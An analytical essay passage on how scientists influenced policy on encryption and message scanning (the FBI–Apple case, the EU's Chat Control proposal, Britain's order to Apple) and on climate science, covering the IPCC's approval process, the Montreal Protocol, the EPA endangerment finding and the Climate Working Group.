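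The attack came that December, when a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work, and in February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software to help unlock it. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes and imposed delays between guesses. The new software would have removed both protections and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. At about 80 milliseconds a guess, a computer could then try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 14 minutes, or all one million six-digit passcodes in about 22 hours.

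Apple refused, arguing that the government could demand the same software again for other phones. The day before the hearing, the Justice Department said that an outside party had offered another way to unlock the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. The department's inspector general found in 2018 that the FBI had not asked all its suppliers for help before going to court, and that one of them had nearly finished a method of unlocking it. The finding weakened the government's claim that it needed Apple's help, but no court settled whether the government could compel the company to provide it.

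Later events supported the cryptographers' warning that systems built to give governments access would become targets. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies, including systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Some of the same officials then advised people to use encrypted messages.

### The case for access

Security agencies argue that a judge can authorise the police to search a house or tap a telephone, and that a company should not be able to put its customers' messages beyond the reach of a warrant. Some of the people making this case are technical experts. In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could secretly add an investigator to a suspect's conversation, leaving the encryption intact. Critics replied that the company would have to deceive its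 users about who was in the conversation, and that users could then never trust the app.

Child-protection groups have a different problem, because they want to find abuse that nobody has reported. Companies that can read messages can check them for known images of abuse and alert the authorities. End-to-end encryption prevents this, because only the sender and receiver can read the messages. Meta, for years the largest source of such alerts, made end-to-end encryption the default in Facebook Messenger in 2023.

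The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material online, considers matching known images effective, proven in use and compatible with privacy, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). In December 2026 it told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the EU agreed a law without delay (O'Keeffe, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*, 2026). Opponents of scanning have often criticised this case more effectively than they have proposed other ways to find the children.

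### Client-side scanning and false alarms

Client-side scanning is meant to satisfy both sides. Software on the user's phone checks a message before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. To find known images, the software computes a short fingerprint of each picture, designed to survive resizing and compression, and compares it with a list of fingerprints. To find new images, or adults grooming children, it has to estimate what a picture or conversation contains.

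Apple announced such a system for photographs in August 2021. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting program and produced different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September and abandoned it in 2022. In October 2021, 14 researchers, many of whom had co-written *Keys Under Doormats*, argued that scanning on every device would in effect be bulk interception.

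The best-known objection to scanning messages is that false alarms would far outnumber correct ones. Suppose a service scans ten billion messages a day and wrongly flags one innocent message in a thousand, raising ten million false alarms. If one message in a million is abusive and the scanner catches 90 per cent of those, it would also raise 9,000 correct alarms, or about one in every 1,100. Checking every alarm for 30 seconds would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days.

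The result depends heavily on the error rate. A matching system that was wrong once in a billion messages would raise only ten false alarms a day. A service can also wait for several matches before reporting anyone, as Apple planned to. This helps less than it would if errors were independent, because a parent with one wrongly flagged beach photograph probably has a dozen more like it.

*Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), which 594 researchers had signed by 1 December, argues that nobody can yet detect new images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. At a 2 per cent error rate, scanning ten billion messages would produce 200 million false alarms. For known images, the researchers instead cite recent work on PhotoDNA, a widely used Microsoft fingerprinting system, which found that people could evade such systems easily or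 create images that falsely incriminate others. The false-alarm arithmetic is therefore a very strong argument against searching everyone's messages for new images or grooming, but a weak one against matching known images, where the researchers have to rely on the security risks.

### Five letters to the European Union

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would let authorities order companies to scan their users' messages, including encrypted ones. Critics named it "Chat Control". Both the elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree to it before it becomes law. Approval in the Council generally requires 55 per cent of the states, with 65 per cent of the EU's population, so a few states can block a proposal if Germany is among them.

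Scientists have sent five open letters about it.

| Letter | Proposal at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Commission's compulsory scanning orders | In November the Parliament voted to protect end-to-end encryption and require judicial approval for targeted orders |
| May 2024 | Belgium's version, with orders aimed at riskier services | The Council did not agree |
| September 2024 | Hungary's version, with compulsory scanning for known images | The Netherlands refused its support, and the Council did not agree |
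| September 2025 | Denmark's version, again including encrypted services | Denmark gave up compulsory scanning, and in November the Council backed voluntary scanning |
| December 2026 | Ireland's version, with permanent voluntary scanning | Talks were due to resume on 8 December |

Google, Meta, Microsoft and others were already voluntarily scanning unencrypted messages under a temporary exception to EU privacy law. In March 2026 the Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exception lapsed on 3 April, according to a later update to Pingen's *CSAM Regulation* (2025). Some companies kept scanning. In July the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, got a new version passed through what Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026) describes as a political manoeuvre. The new version lasts until April 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted services,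 according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

The two sides still disagree about the permanent law. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable that anoni.net summarises. The Parliament's negotiators want to allow searches only for known images, and only if the searches target particular users and are approved in advance.

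### Is encrypted content still excluded?

In June 2026, *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister 2026) reported from leaked documents that the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the law. The signatories of the December letter nevertheless feared that the latest proposal might allow companies to scan such content on users' phones.

Both were right about the text in front of them, but the June agreement was narrower than it sounded. A note of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), includes encrypted communications in the law's scope. It adds that the law would not weaken or circumvent security measures, or oblige companies to decrypt messages or create access to them. This rules out compulsory decryption, but it is less clear whether a company could choose to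 scan encrypted messages. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) reports that in October the Council's presidency was still describing voluntary scanning as limited to messages without end-to-end encryption.

Then Ireland, which held the presidency, proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that the German Bar Association, which opposes the proposal, thinks this could permit client-side scanning. A government that wanted to keep encrypted messages exempt would have little reason to delete the protection, although deleting it is not quite the same as authorising scanning. As of early December, the temporary law exempted encrypted messages, and their treatment under the permanent law was undecided again.

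The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new negotiating mandate. No result had become public by 5 December. The negotiators hoped to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the temporary law stays in force.

### What the letters changed

The Parliament's position of November 2023 is the text closest to what the scientists asked for, and it came four months after their first letter. But the EU's data protection authorities had given their opinion on the proposal in July 2022, and the Council's lawyers, who consider untargeted scanning of private messages unlawful, had given theirs in April 2023. The letter probably strengthened a position that many members of the Parliament already held.

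The Dutch government's refusal in October 2024 to support compulsory client-side scanning is better evidence of technical influence, though much of the credit belongs to the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence and security service. The government told parliament that the error rates meant too great an intrusion on privacy when so many people could be affected, which was also the scientists' argument. It also cited the AIVD's advice that a system with access to so many phones posed "too large a security risk for our digital resilience", in the translation published in berthub.eu's *CSAM Regulation Update*. An intelligence service might be expected to welcome access to phones, so its opposition was especially persuasive, much as Bethe's support for the theory of muffled nuclear tests had been.

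No single country could block the law. Pingen attributes Denmark's retreat in 2025 to opposition from several governments, particularly Germany's, and to worries about mass surveillance and data protection law. The scientists had written a month before Germany's refusal became public, but their objections were already two years old. The scientists probably did not determine how Germany voted, but they helped give opponents respectable technical reasons. Without those reasons, some governments might have accepted the claim that client-side scanning leaves encryption intact.

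The letters had least effect on voluntary scanning. The scientists' objection to high error rates applies equally to voluntary and compulsory scanning, yet the Council voted to make voluntary scanning permanent. Italy and the Netherlands refused to support this, according to statements in the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026). Italy objected to letting private companies, mostly from outside Europe, scan messages in bulk without proper checks. The Netherlands objected that a permanent rule would end the periodic review of whether scanning was justified. If most governments had accepted the error-rate argument, they would have limited voluntary scanning too. They seem to have been more worried about forcing companies to break encryption than about error rates.

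The scientists therefore influenced the reasons given for decisions more than the decisions themselves. They did help shift the debate from whether companies must scan everyone's messages to whether they may, and whether a judge must first name a suspect. They have had almost no effect on how companies scan unencrypted messages, which several companies kept doing even when the law no longer allowed it.

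### Britain's order to Apple

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also gave the regulator power to require companies to scan messages. During the debate on the bill, researchers objected that nobody could scan encrypted messages safely, and WhatsApp and Signal threatened to leave the country. The government kept the power in the law, but the critics delayed its use by getting the government to say that the regulator would require scanning only when it was technically feasible.

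In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts online backups so that Apple has no key. The order reportedly covered users anywhere in the world. The Washington Post revealed the order in February, and two weeks later Apple withdrew the feature from Britain instead of creating a way to access the data. This still gave the British authorities part of what they wanted, because Apple can read ordinary backups and hand them over in response to a warrant.

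More than 100 organisations, companies and security experts signed a letter against the order, and Apple challenged it before a tribunal, but Britain seems to have yielded to pressure from Washington instead. American officials objected to a foreign government reading Americans' data, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British users. Apple was still not offering the feature in Britain. The government neither confirms nor denies such orders, and the law forbids companies to reveal them, so the new order's status is uncertain.

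This secrecy put the cryptographers in a much weaker position than they had in Brussels. They could criticise each version of the EU law before governments voted on it, because drafts were leaked or published. In Britain, they learned of the first order only after the Home Office had issued it, and they have never seen its technical requirements.

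## The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

Cryptographers usually had to wait for a government to propose something before they could criticise it, but climate scientists have had a standing arrangement with nearly all the world's governments since 1988. That year, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC as an assessment body, which reviews research but does none of its own. Its member governments must agree on every sentence of the summary that most officials and journalists read.

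### Why governments wanted their own panel

Governments already had independent advice on climate change. In October 1985, scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, as individuals rather than national representatives. They concluded that greenhouse gases could cause more warming in the first half of the 21st century than people had ever experienced, and recommended that governments start to consider a treaty. A small advisory group that followed up on the meeting also had no government appointees.

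Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, then wrote to George Shultz, the US secretary of state, calling for international action. According to the Environmental Defense Fund, which was campaigning on the issue, the US government decided after long discussion that it could support an intergovernmental scientific panel as a first step. American officials disagreed about what should follow, with the Environmental Protection Agency open to a treaty and the Energy Department distrustful of the Villach conclusions. Pearce and Mahony (2023) write that the competing departments all wanted governments to oversee such consequential research. A panel suited both camps because it could lead to a treaty or delay one. Allan, in a survey of research on climate governance, writes that the panel's purpose was to "reassert governmental control" over work that the UN agency and activist scientists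 had been driving.

Governments gained a good deal of control over the panel. They decide whether it writes a report, what the report covers and when it appears. They also elect the scientists who lead the work, nominate most of the authors, approve the summary and set the budget, but they don't write the chapters. Officials who hoped a panel would cause delay were probably disappointed, since the first report was ready in two years and treaty negotiations began within months of its release.

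### The making of a report

A full set of reports takes five to seven years. De Pryck, in *Governmental Approval*, and O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck (2024), in *Inside the IPCC*, describe a process with roughly six steps:

1. Experts and officials draft an outline, and governments approve its chapter titles and bullet points. Oil-producing countries have sometimes objected even to the term "fossil fuel" at this stage.
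2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The panel's elected scientific leaders choose among them, looking for a spread of regions and disciplines. The authors work unpaid.
3. The authors work in three groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (cutting emissions). Outside experts and then governments comment on the drafts. For the sixth set of reports, 782 authors reviewed 66,000 papers and received almost 200,000 comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*.
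4. About 50 authors in each group draft the Summary for Policymakers, which is around 30 pages long. Governments comment on this too, and the authors often drop passages that they don't expect to survive.
5. Delegates meet the authors for about a week and approve the summary line by line. Any government can object to any sentence.
6. Governments accept the full report as a whole, without discussing each line.

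At the approval session, a screen shows the sentence under discussion and its authors explain the evidence. If a few delegations object, they work out new wording with the authors in a corridor. If many object, two delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country, chair a separate meeting that may last for days. If they still cannot agree, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or delete the passage. Delegates hate having their country named in a footnote, so the threat of one often makes them give way.

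The authors judge whether a proposed change fits the underlying report. De Pryck writes that the panel could hardly accept a change against their will without exposing itself to severe criticism. The authors can therefore block unsupported statements, but a government can still keep a well-supported statement out of the summary by refusing to accept it. The authors can respond by threatening to resign. This worked in 2014, when the philosopher John Broome and other authors made the threat as delegates were close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The two sides agreed on a text the next day.

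### How the text changes

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) measures how governments' comments and the approval session change the text. It compares the draft sent to governments with the final version for all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth sets of reports, published in 2007 and in 2013 and 2014. Every summary grew, by 17 to 53 per cent. In the later set, the average length rose from 8,309 words to 10,518.

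They then classified all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts and adaptation, labelling each with up to two purposes. The summary's authors made 598 of these changes before the session, after reading governments' written comments, and the other 288 during it.

| Purpose | Share of purposes before the session | Share during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
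| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| More complete examples | 8% | 15% |
| Relevance to policy | 6% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |

Most of the changes came from the summary's authors, and delegates mainly asked for examples and material they could use, which doesn't fit the popular picture of politicians gutting the science. But Christopher Field, who co-wrote the study, had co-chaired the group that wrote this summary, so he was partly judging his own work. Counting changes also gives a new example the same weight as the removal of an important finding.

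The exceptions were in politically important places. In the 2014 mitigation summary, a section on international cooperation shrank by 66 per cent, from 677 words to 233. The summary also lost three figures that grouped countries' emissions by region or income. Governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement at the time, and the groupings had implications for which countries should cut their emissions. But some sensitive findings got more space, such as the passage on observed warming in the 2013 summary on physical science, which grew by 64 per cent.

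China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage on cumulative emissions in that summary, but it nearly doubled in length. The passage supports the idea of a carbon budget, a fixed total of carbon dioxide that the world can emit before it passes a given temperature. *Changing climate change*, a history of the idea, reports that the IPCC authors had learned from review comments and rumours to expect opposition, and had prepared for it.

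### Who prevails in the room

About 30 of the hundred or so governments that attend do most of the talking. In *The Politics of Approval*, Hughes (2024) counted the interventions recorded in published accounts of the sessions for the three main reports of the sixth assessment. The European Union and its members made 24 per cent of the interventions, India 15, Saudi Arabia 11 and the United States 9.

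The countries with most influence over the drafts are mostly rich. The United States, Germany and Britain supplied 34 per cent of the authors who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth sets of reports. One author told O'Reilly and colleagues that developing countries speak up so much at the end because they have less chance to shape the report earlier. This is a fair defence of many interventions that richer countries regard as obstruction, but a weaker defence of Saudi Arabia's. At the 2022 session on mitigation, Saudi delegates tried at least seven times to insert the word "unabated" into sentences about reducing emissions. The change would have left room for burning fossil fuels if the carbon was captured.

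Stamina also matters. Small delegations can't attend several meetings at once, and the most contentious passages tend to come up late at night near the end of a session. "At 4 am you just say yes," one author said. The 2023 session on the synthesis report, which combines the findings of the three groups, finished 49 hours late, after many delegates from developing countries had gone home.

The best-documented recent deletion happened at the 2022 mitigation session. The authors had drawn a figure comparing current investment in cutting emissions with the amount needed, by sector, by region, and for developed and developing countries. The United States objected to the last division, which put China among the developing countries. The authors offered to remove that division, but China insisted on keeping it, and the co-chair dropped the whole figure, complaining that they were losing it "because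 of four words". Nobody had shown that the figure was wrong. It stayed in the longer technical summary, which far fewer people read.

Governments don't always get the changes they want. At the session on impacts that February, China tried to weaken a section on the risks of passing 1.5°C of warming, even temporarily. It won a caveat about limited evidence and some vaguer wording in one paragraph. The authors kept the section's main statement, made with high confidence, that passing 1.5°C would expose people and ecosystems to additional severe risks.

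These accounts are compatible with Mach's figures. Most changes are harmless or useful, and a few governments concentrate their efforts on the small number of passages that could affect treaty negotiations.

### Ownership or a blunter message?

The main argument for this laborious procedure is that governments find it hard to dispute findings they have approved. Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of its latest report because they had all approved it. O'Reilly and colleagues think this has largely worked. Negotiators at climate talks rarely argue about whether people are warming the planet, so they can discuss what to do about it.

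Critics reply that a text everyone can accept will not identify who is responsible. The Intercept (2022) complained that the latest mitigation report identified politics and corporate power as the main obstacles to action but that its summary left this out. Governments may have had little to delete in this case, since O'Reilly and colleagues write that the political obstacles never came close to appearing in the summary. Authors who expect governments to object can weaken their own text before any delegate sees it, and comparing drafts, as Mach did, would not reveal this.

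According to a chapter on governments by Hughes, Peter Haas doubts that his theory of epistemic communities applies to the IPCC, and has criticised the panel for being intergovernmental. Scientists with a shared policy aim, like those at Villach, fit his definition better than a panel whose member governments have aims as different as Tuvalu's and Saudi Arabia's.

Ownership is also less binding than Pachauri suggested. In October 2018 the United States approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, but had a statement added to the minutes saying its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later, it joined Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait in refusing to "welcome" the report at the UN climate talks.

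The approval procedure has probably been worthwhile for the physical science. Delegates have mostly failed to remove the central findings, and a government that has approved them looks foolish if it calls them a fraud. The case is much weaker for mitigation, where the most useful findings concern who emits, who pays and which policies have failed, and these are the findings delegates are most likely to remove. Some researchers have proposed handling these questions in a separate process that governments don't control, and the record supports that proposal.

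### Three reports and what governments did

In its first report, in 1990, the panel said it was certain that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, but could not yet tell whether people had caused the warming observed so far. That December the UN General Assembly opened negotiations on a treaty, and governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in June 1992. The report helped by giving negotiators an agreed account of the problem. But political pressure for a treaty had been growing since the hot American summer of 1988, so governments would probably have agreed a convention without the report, perhaps a few years later. The report had much less effect on the treaty's terms. The panel calculated that stabilising atmospheric carbon dioxide at its 1990 level would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60 per cent. The convention only asked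 rich countries to aim to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000, because the United States refused a binding limit.

The second report, which governments approved in Madrid in November 1995, concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Saudi Arabia's delegation, which was exchanging notes with the fossil fuel lobbyist Don Pearlman, objected repeatedly. It skipped the side meeting where other delegates and the authors agreed on the wording, then reopened the argument in the main session. When Ben Santer, a lead author, complained, the Saudi delegate told him his job was to serve governments, not to have an independent opinion. Saudi Arabia withdrew its objection when it faced being the only country named in a footnote.

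After the session, Santer revised his chapter to respond to reviewers and make it consistent with the summary. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences who had taken no part in the report, accused him in the Wall Street Journal of corrupting the review process. The panel's leaders and Santer's co-authors replied that the changes followed the rules. Later research greatly strengthened the chapter's conclusion. The critics presented ordinary editing as fraud, though changing a chapter after governments had met to approve the summary was a real source of confusion.

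The following month, the United States announced that it would accept binding limits on emissions, and its officials cited the new science. This led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Governments had already agreed in April 1995 to negotiate stronger commitments, so the report mainly influenced how far the Clinton administration would go. The Senate was never likely to ratify the protocol, and Clinton didn't submit it.

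The 2018 report on 1.5°C is the panel's strongest claim to have changed decisions. Governments had chosen that goal and requested the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, and Hughes notes that few scientists had studied the goal before then. The panel's scientists found that keeping warming to about 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by around 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero, where removals balance any remaining emissions, around 2050. The European Union and Britain adopted net-zero targets for 2050 in 2019, and by the end of 2021 countries responsible for most of the world's emissions had announced a target of some kind. But the Paris Agreement already called for such a balance in the second half of the century, and Sweden had set a date in 2017. Without the report, many governments would probably still have adopted some long-term target,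 but they would have had less reason to settle on 2050.

Emissions have not followed these targets. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025, and was more than 10 per cent above its 2010 level when, according to the 2018 report, it needed to be falling fast. It might have risen further without climate policy. The panel has had a large influence on the questions governments ask about climate change and the reasons they give, some influence on the goals they set, and much less on how much they emit. It has also affected how they carry out their agreements, since they use its methods to count their emissions.

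### Why the ozone treaty worked better

Advice on the ozone layer had much better results. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. National reviews differed on the extent of the damage until NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other bodies produced a joint international assessment in 1986. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed on a complete phase-out and moved the deadline up to 1996. Production of ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

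The scientists who wrote the ozone assessments did not need governments to approve their summaries line by line. This may have made the summaries sharper, but it probably explains little of the difference in results, because governments also accepted the IPCC's main findings and then did far less about them.

The CFC industry was very different from the fossil fuel industry. A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and it could expect to sell the replacements. Fossil fuels supply around four-fifths of the world's energy, and national budgets depend on them.

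Cheap substitutes were not readily available, though. DuPont had cut back its search for them around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. The treaty set up panels of engineers, many from companies that used CFCs, to report which uses firms could give up. Some electronics manufacturers found they could save money by cleaning circuit boards with water-based methods.

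DuPont's behaviour in March 1988 is the best evidence that the science mattered. On 4 March its chairman told three senators that the scientific evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The new evidence is a better explanation for this reversal than the cost of substitutes, which can't have changed much in three weeks.

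Governments restricted CFCs mainly because of the science, since without it there was no reason to restrict such useful and apparently harmless gases. But the small number of producers and the affordable substitutes better explain why governments acted so quickly and completely. If CFCs had been as hard to replace as coal and oil, the Montreal Protocol might well have resembled the climate convention of 1992.

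### The dispute over the seventh report

Governments are now using their control over the panel's schedule. The Paris Agreement requires them to review their collective progress every five years, and the next review, or global stocktake, ends at a summit in late 2028. The European Union, small island states and many of the poorest countries want all three main reports of the seventh set to come out before then. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, China and Kenya want more time. In October 2026, at a meeting in Addis Ababa, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on dates, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options that remained:

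| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The countries that want more time say that a rushed schedule would harm the science and make it harder for developing countries to take part. They have a point, because the panel chose its authors only in August 2025. The stocktake's technical phase also ends in June 2028, so even the fastest options would deliver only the physical science report in time. But the other two reports could still inform ministers at the summit, and many of the poorest countries, which a rushed process would supposedly hurt, want the early dates. Several of the governments asking for delay also depend heavily on fossil fuels. Harlan and Friedman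 (2026), in *Timing of Climate Science Reports Ignites a Hot Fight at U.N. Talks*, reported from the November climate summit that Al Gore, the former US vice president, had accused Saudi Arabia of trying to destroy the panel.

The dispute spread to the budget, because some countries thought that certain spending plans favoured certain dates. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the panel's staff could not have spent money the panel already had. The panel agreed on one at an online meeting in early December, and Basu (2026), in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, presents this as clearing the way for all the planned reports. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting, however, describes a partial budget that Jim Skea, the panel's chair, called a "severe compromise". A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries had managed to take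 part.

Governments put off deciding the timetable again, until their next in-person meeting. Skea had warned that the reports could meet the 2028 deadline only if governments agreed on dates by the end of 2026, so the supporters of delay have probably got what they wanted without a vote. They haven't changed the science, but ministers may have to take stock in 2028 without new assessments of impacts and mitigation.

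### The American withdrawal

The United States helped to create the panel and is now leaving it. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum withdrawing the country from 66 international organisations. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) lists the IPCC and the climate convention among them. Under the memorandum, federal agencies must stop taking part in these bodies and funding them, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The administration had already kept American officials from attending a panel meeting in February 2025. The IPCC has no treaty of its own, so a later president could bring the country back simply by sending delegates.

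American scientists can still write for the panel because observer organisations can also nominate authors. This matters because the United States supplied 14 per cent of the authors who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth sets of reports, more than any other country. The panel loses American money and the support of American agencies. The government gives up the oversight its officials wanted in 1988, since it cannot block a figure, as it did in 2022, unless it attends the meeting.

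The US government's approval of earlier reports does not seem to restrain it either. After the November 2026 climate summit, Trump wrote that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. In *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'*, Yandell (2026) found that the group had done none of this, and that Trump was probably distorting new emissions scenarios that other scientists had proposed.

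## Climate science in national government: the United States and Britain

The American government had sound advice about climate change more than 20 years before it helped to create the IPCC. PSAC's report on pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965), included a 23-page appendix on carbon dioxide, which Physics Today calls the first official warning from scientists to policymakers. The panel behind it, led by the oceanographer Roger Revelle, expected the burning of coal, oil and gas to raise carbon dioxide in the air by 14 to 30 per cent by 2000, and the actual rise was 15.5 per cent. According to Rahmstorf (2015), the panel could not say how much warming this would cause, because that required better models and computers. It didn't advise President Johnson to reduce the use of these fuels, and the only remedy it discussed was spreading reflective particles over the oceans.

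In 1979 President Carter's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences for a short summary of the climate problem. Nine scientists under Jule Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), usually called the Charney report. They estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Two American modelling groups had produced results between about 2°C and 4°C. Charney's group looked for anything missing from the models that could greatly reduce the warming, found nothing, and widened the range by half a degree at each end. In the foreword, the chairman of the National Research Council's climate board warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was still 3°C.

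The Academy's next major report, *Changing Climate* (1983), accepted much the same estimate of warming but recommended more research before any move away from fossil fuels. Congress had asked for the report, and William Nierenberg, a physicist and JASON member, chaired the committee. Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, used it to dismiss a more alarming report that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had released a few days earlier. Historians disagree about whether Nierenberg imposed the conclusion or his committee shared it. The physics had hardly changed since 1979, so the difference lay in how the committee weighed the cost of acting early. Officials who did nothing in the 1980s were therefore acting consistently with the Academy's latest advice.

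### How a scientific finding became a duty to regulate

The Clean Air Act gave scientific advice much more force. It requires the head of the EPA to limit any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in their judgement, contributes to pollution likely to endanger public health or welfare. In 2003 the EPA argued that the act did not cover greenhouse gases and that regulating them would be unwise anyway. Massachusetts and others sued, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four, in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. The court held that greenhouse gases were air pollutants and that the EPA had to decide from the science whether they were dangerous. The agency could decline to decide if the science was too uncertain, but not because the president preferred a different policy.

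After this ruling, an EPA administrator who accepted the Charney report had to regulate. President George W. Bush's officials understood this. In December 2007 the EPA emailed the White House a draft finding that greenhouse gases were dangerous, and staff there avoided opening the message.

The EPA issued its endangerment finding in December 2009, under President Obama. The finding covered six gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, and relied mainly on existing reviews by the IPCC, the National Research Council and the government's own climate research programme. According to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026), it was the legal basis for vehicle standards under three successive administrations. It also supported rules for power plants and methane leaks.

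The finding probably made a large difference to policy. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions, but the Senate did not. Without the finding, Obama would have had few legal means of limiting greenhouse gases beyond fuel-economy rules. Scientists had supplied the evidence for decades, but it had this effect only because Congress had made action mandatory by using the word "shall" in the Act, and because plaintiffs sued to enforce it.

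### The Climate Working Group

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump gave the EPA 30 days to report on whether the endangerment finding was still lawful and applicable. In March Lee Zeldin, the agency's new head, announced that he would reconsider it.

A 1990 law requires the government to assess the effects of climate change on the country at least every four years. On 28 April the administration dismissed nearly 400 authors, mostly volunteers, who were working on the sixth National Climate Assessment, and said it was re-evaluating the report's scope. Two scientific societies offered to publish the authors' work, but journal articles don't have the standing of a government assessment. The dismissals made it much less likely that a government assessment would contradict the EPA while the agency was preparing the repeal.

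Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had meanwhile secretly recruited five people to write a different review. John Christy and Roy Spencer produce a widely used satellite temperature record, Judith Curry had headed the earth science department at Georgia Tech, and Ross McKitrick is an economist. Steven Koonin, a physicist, had chaired JASON. All five had publicly criticised mainstream climate science or the policies based on it.

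Emails that the government had to disclose in court show how the Climate Working Group fitted into the repeal. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes several of them. The Fund was suing the government and chose the extracts, but they are hard to read innocently:

- On 14 April 2025 an Energy Department appointee sent the group the relevant sections of the Clean Air Act to help with "targeting your work".
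- On 19 April an official asked for an update on the science relevant to the endangerment finding, and said the EPA wanted the document to be "DOE-branded", meaning published as the Energy Department's.
- On 21 April a member recommended an essay explaining why the administration might prefer to act "without a science paper", since it was harder to argue that research since 2010 had invalidated the finding.
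- On 24 April an official reported that the EPA had agreed to wait for the group's work and include it in the new rule.

The EPA was therefore preparing the repeal before the five finished their report, and at least one of them knew the agency might not need their science.

The report appeared on 29 July 2025, together with the EPA's proposal to repeal the finding. The proposal cited the report 22 times. The five accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that climate models exaggerate the warming, that extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow, and that the economic damage would be smaller than people commonly believe. They added that the direct effect of American policy on the global climate would be too small to detect.

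Wright said he had chosen the five for their rigour and honesty and had not controlled their conclusions. The five said they had agreed to take part only on condition that no official would edit their text. The emails don't contradict this, because they show officials setting the group's task and deadline but not dictating its conclusions. Supporters also object when the members are called cranks. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, a blog post defending the repeal, calls them "five of the top people in the field".

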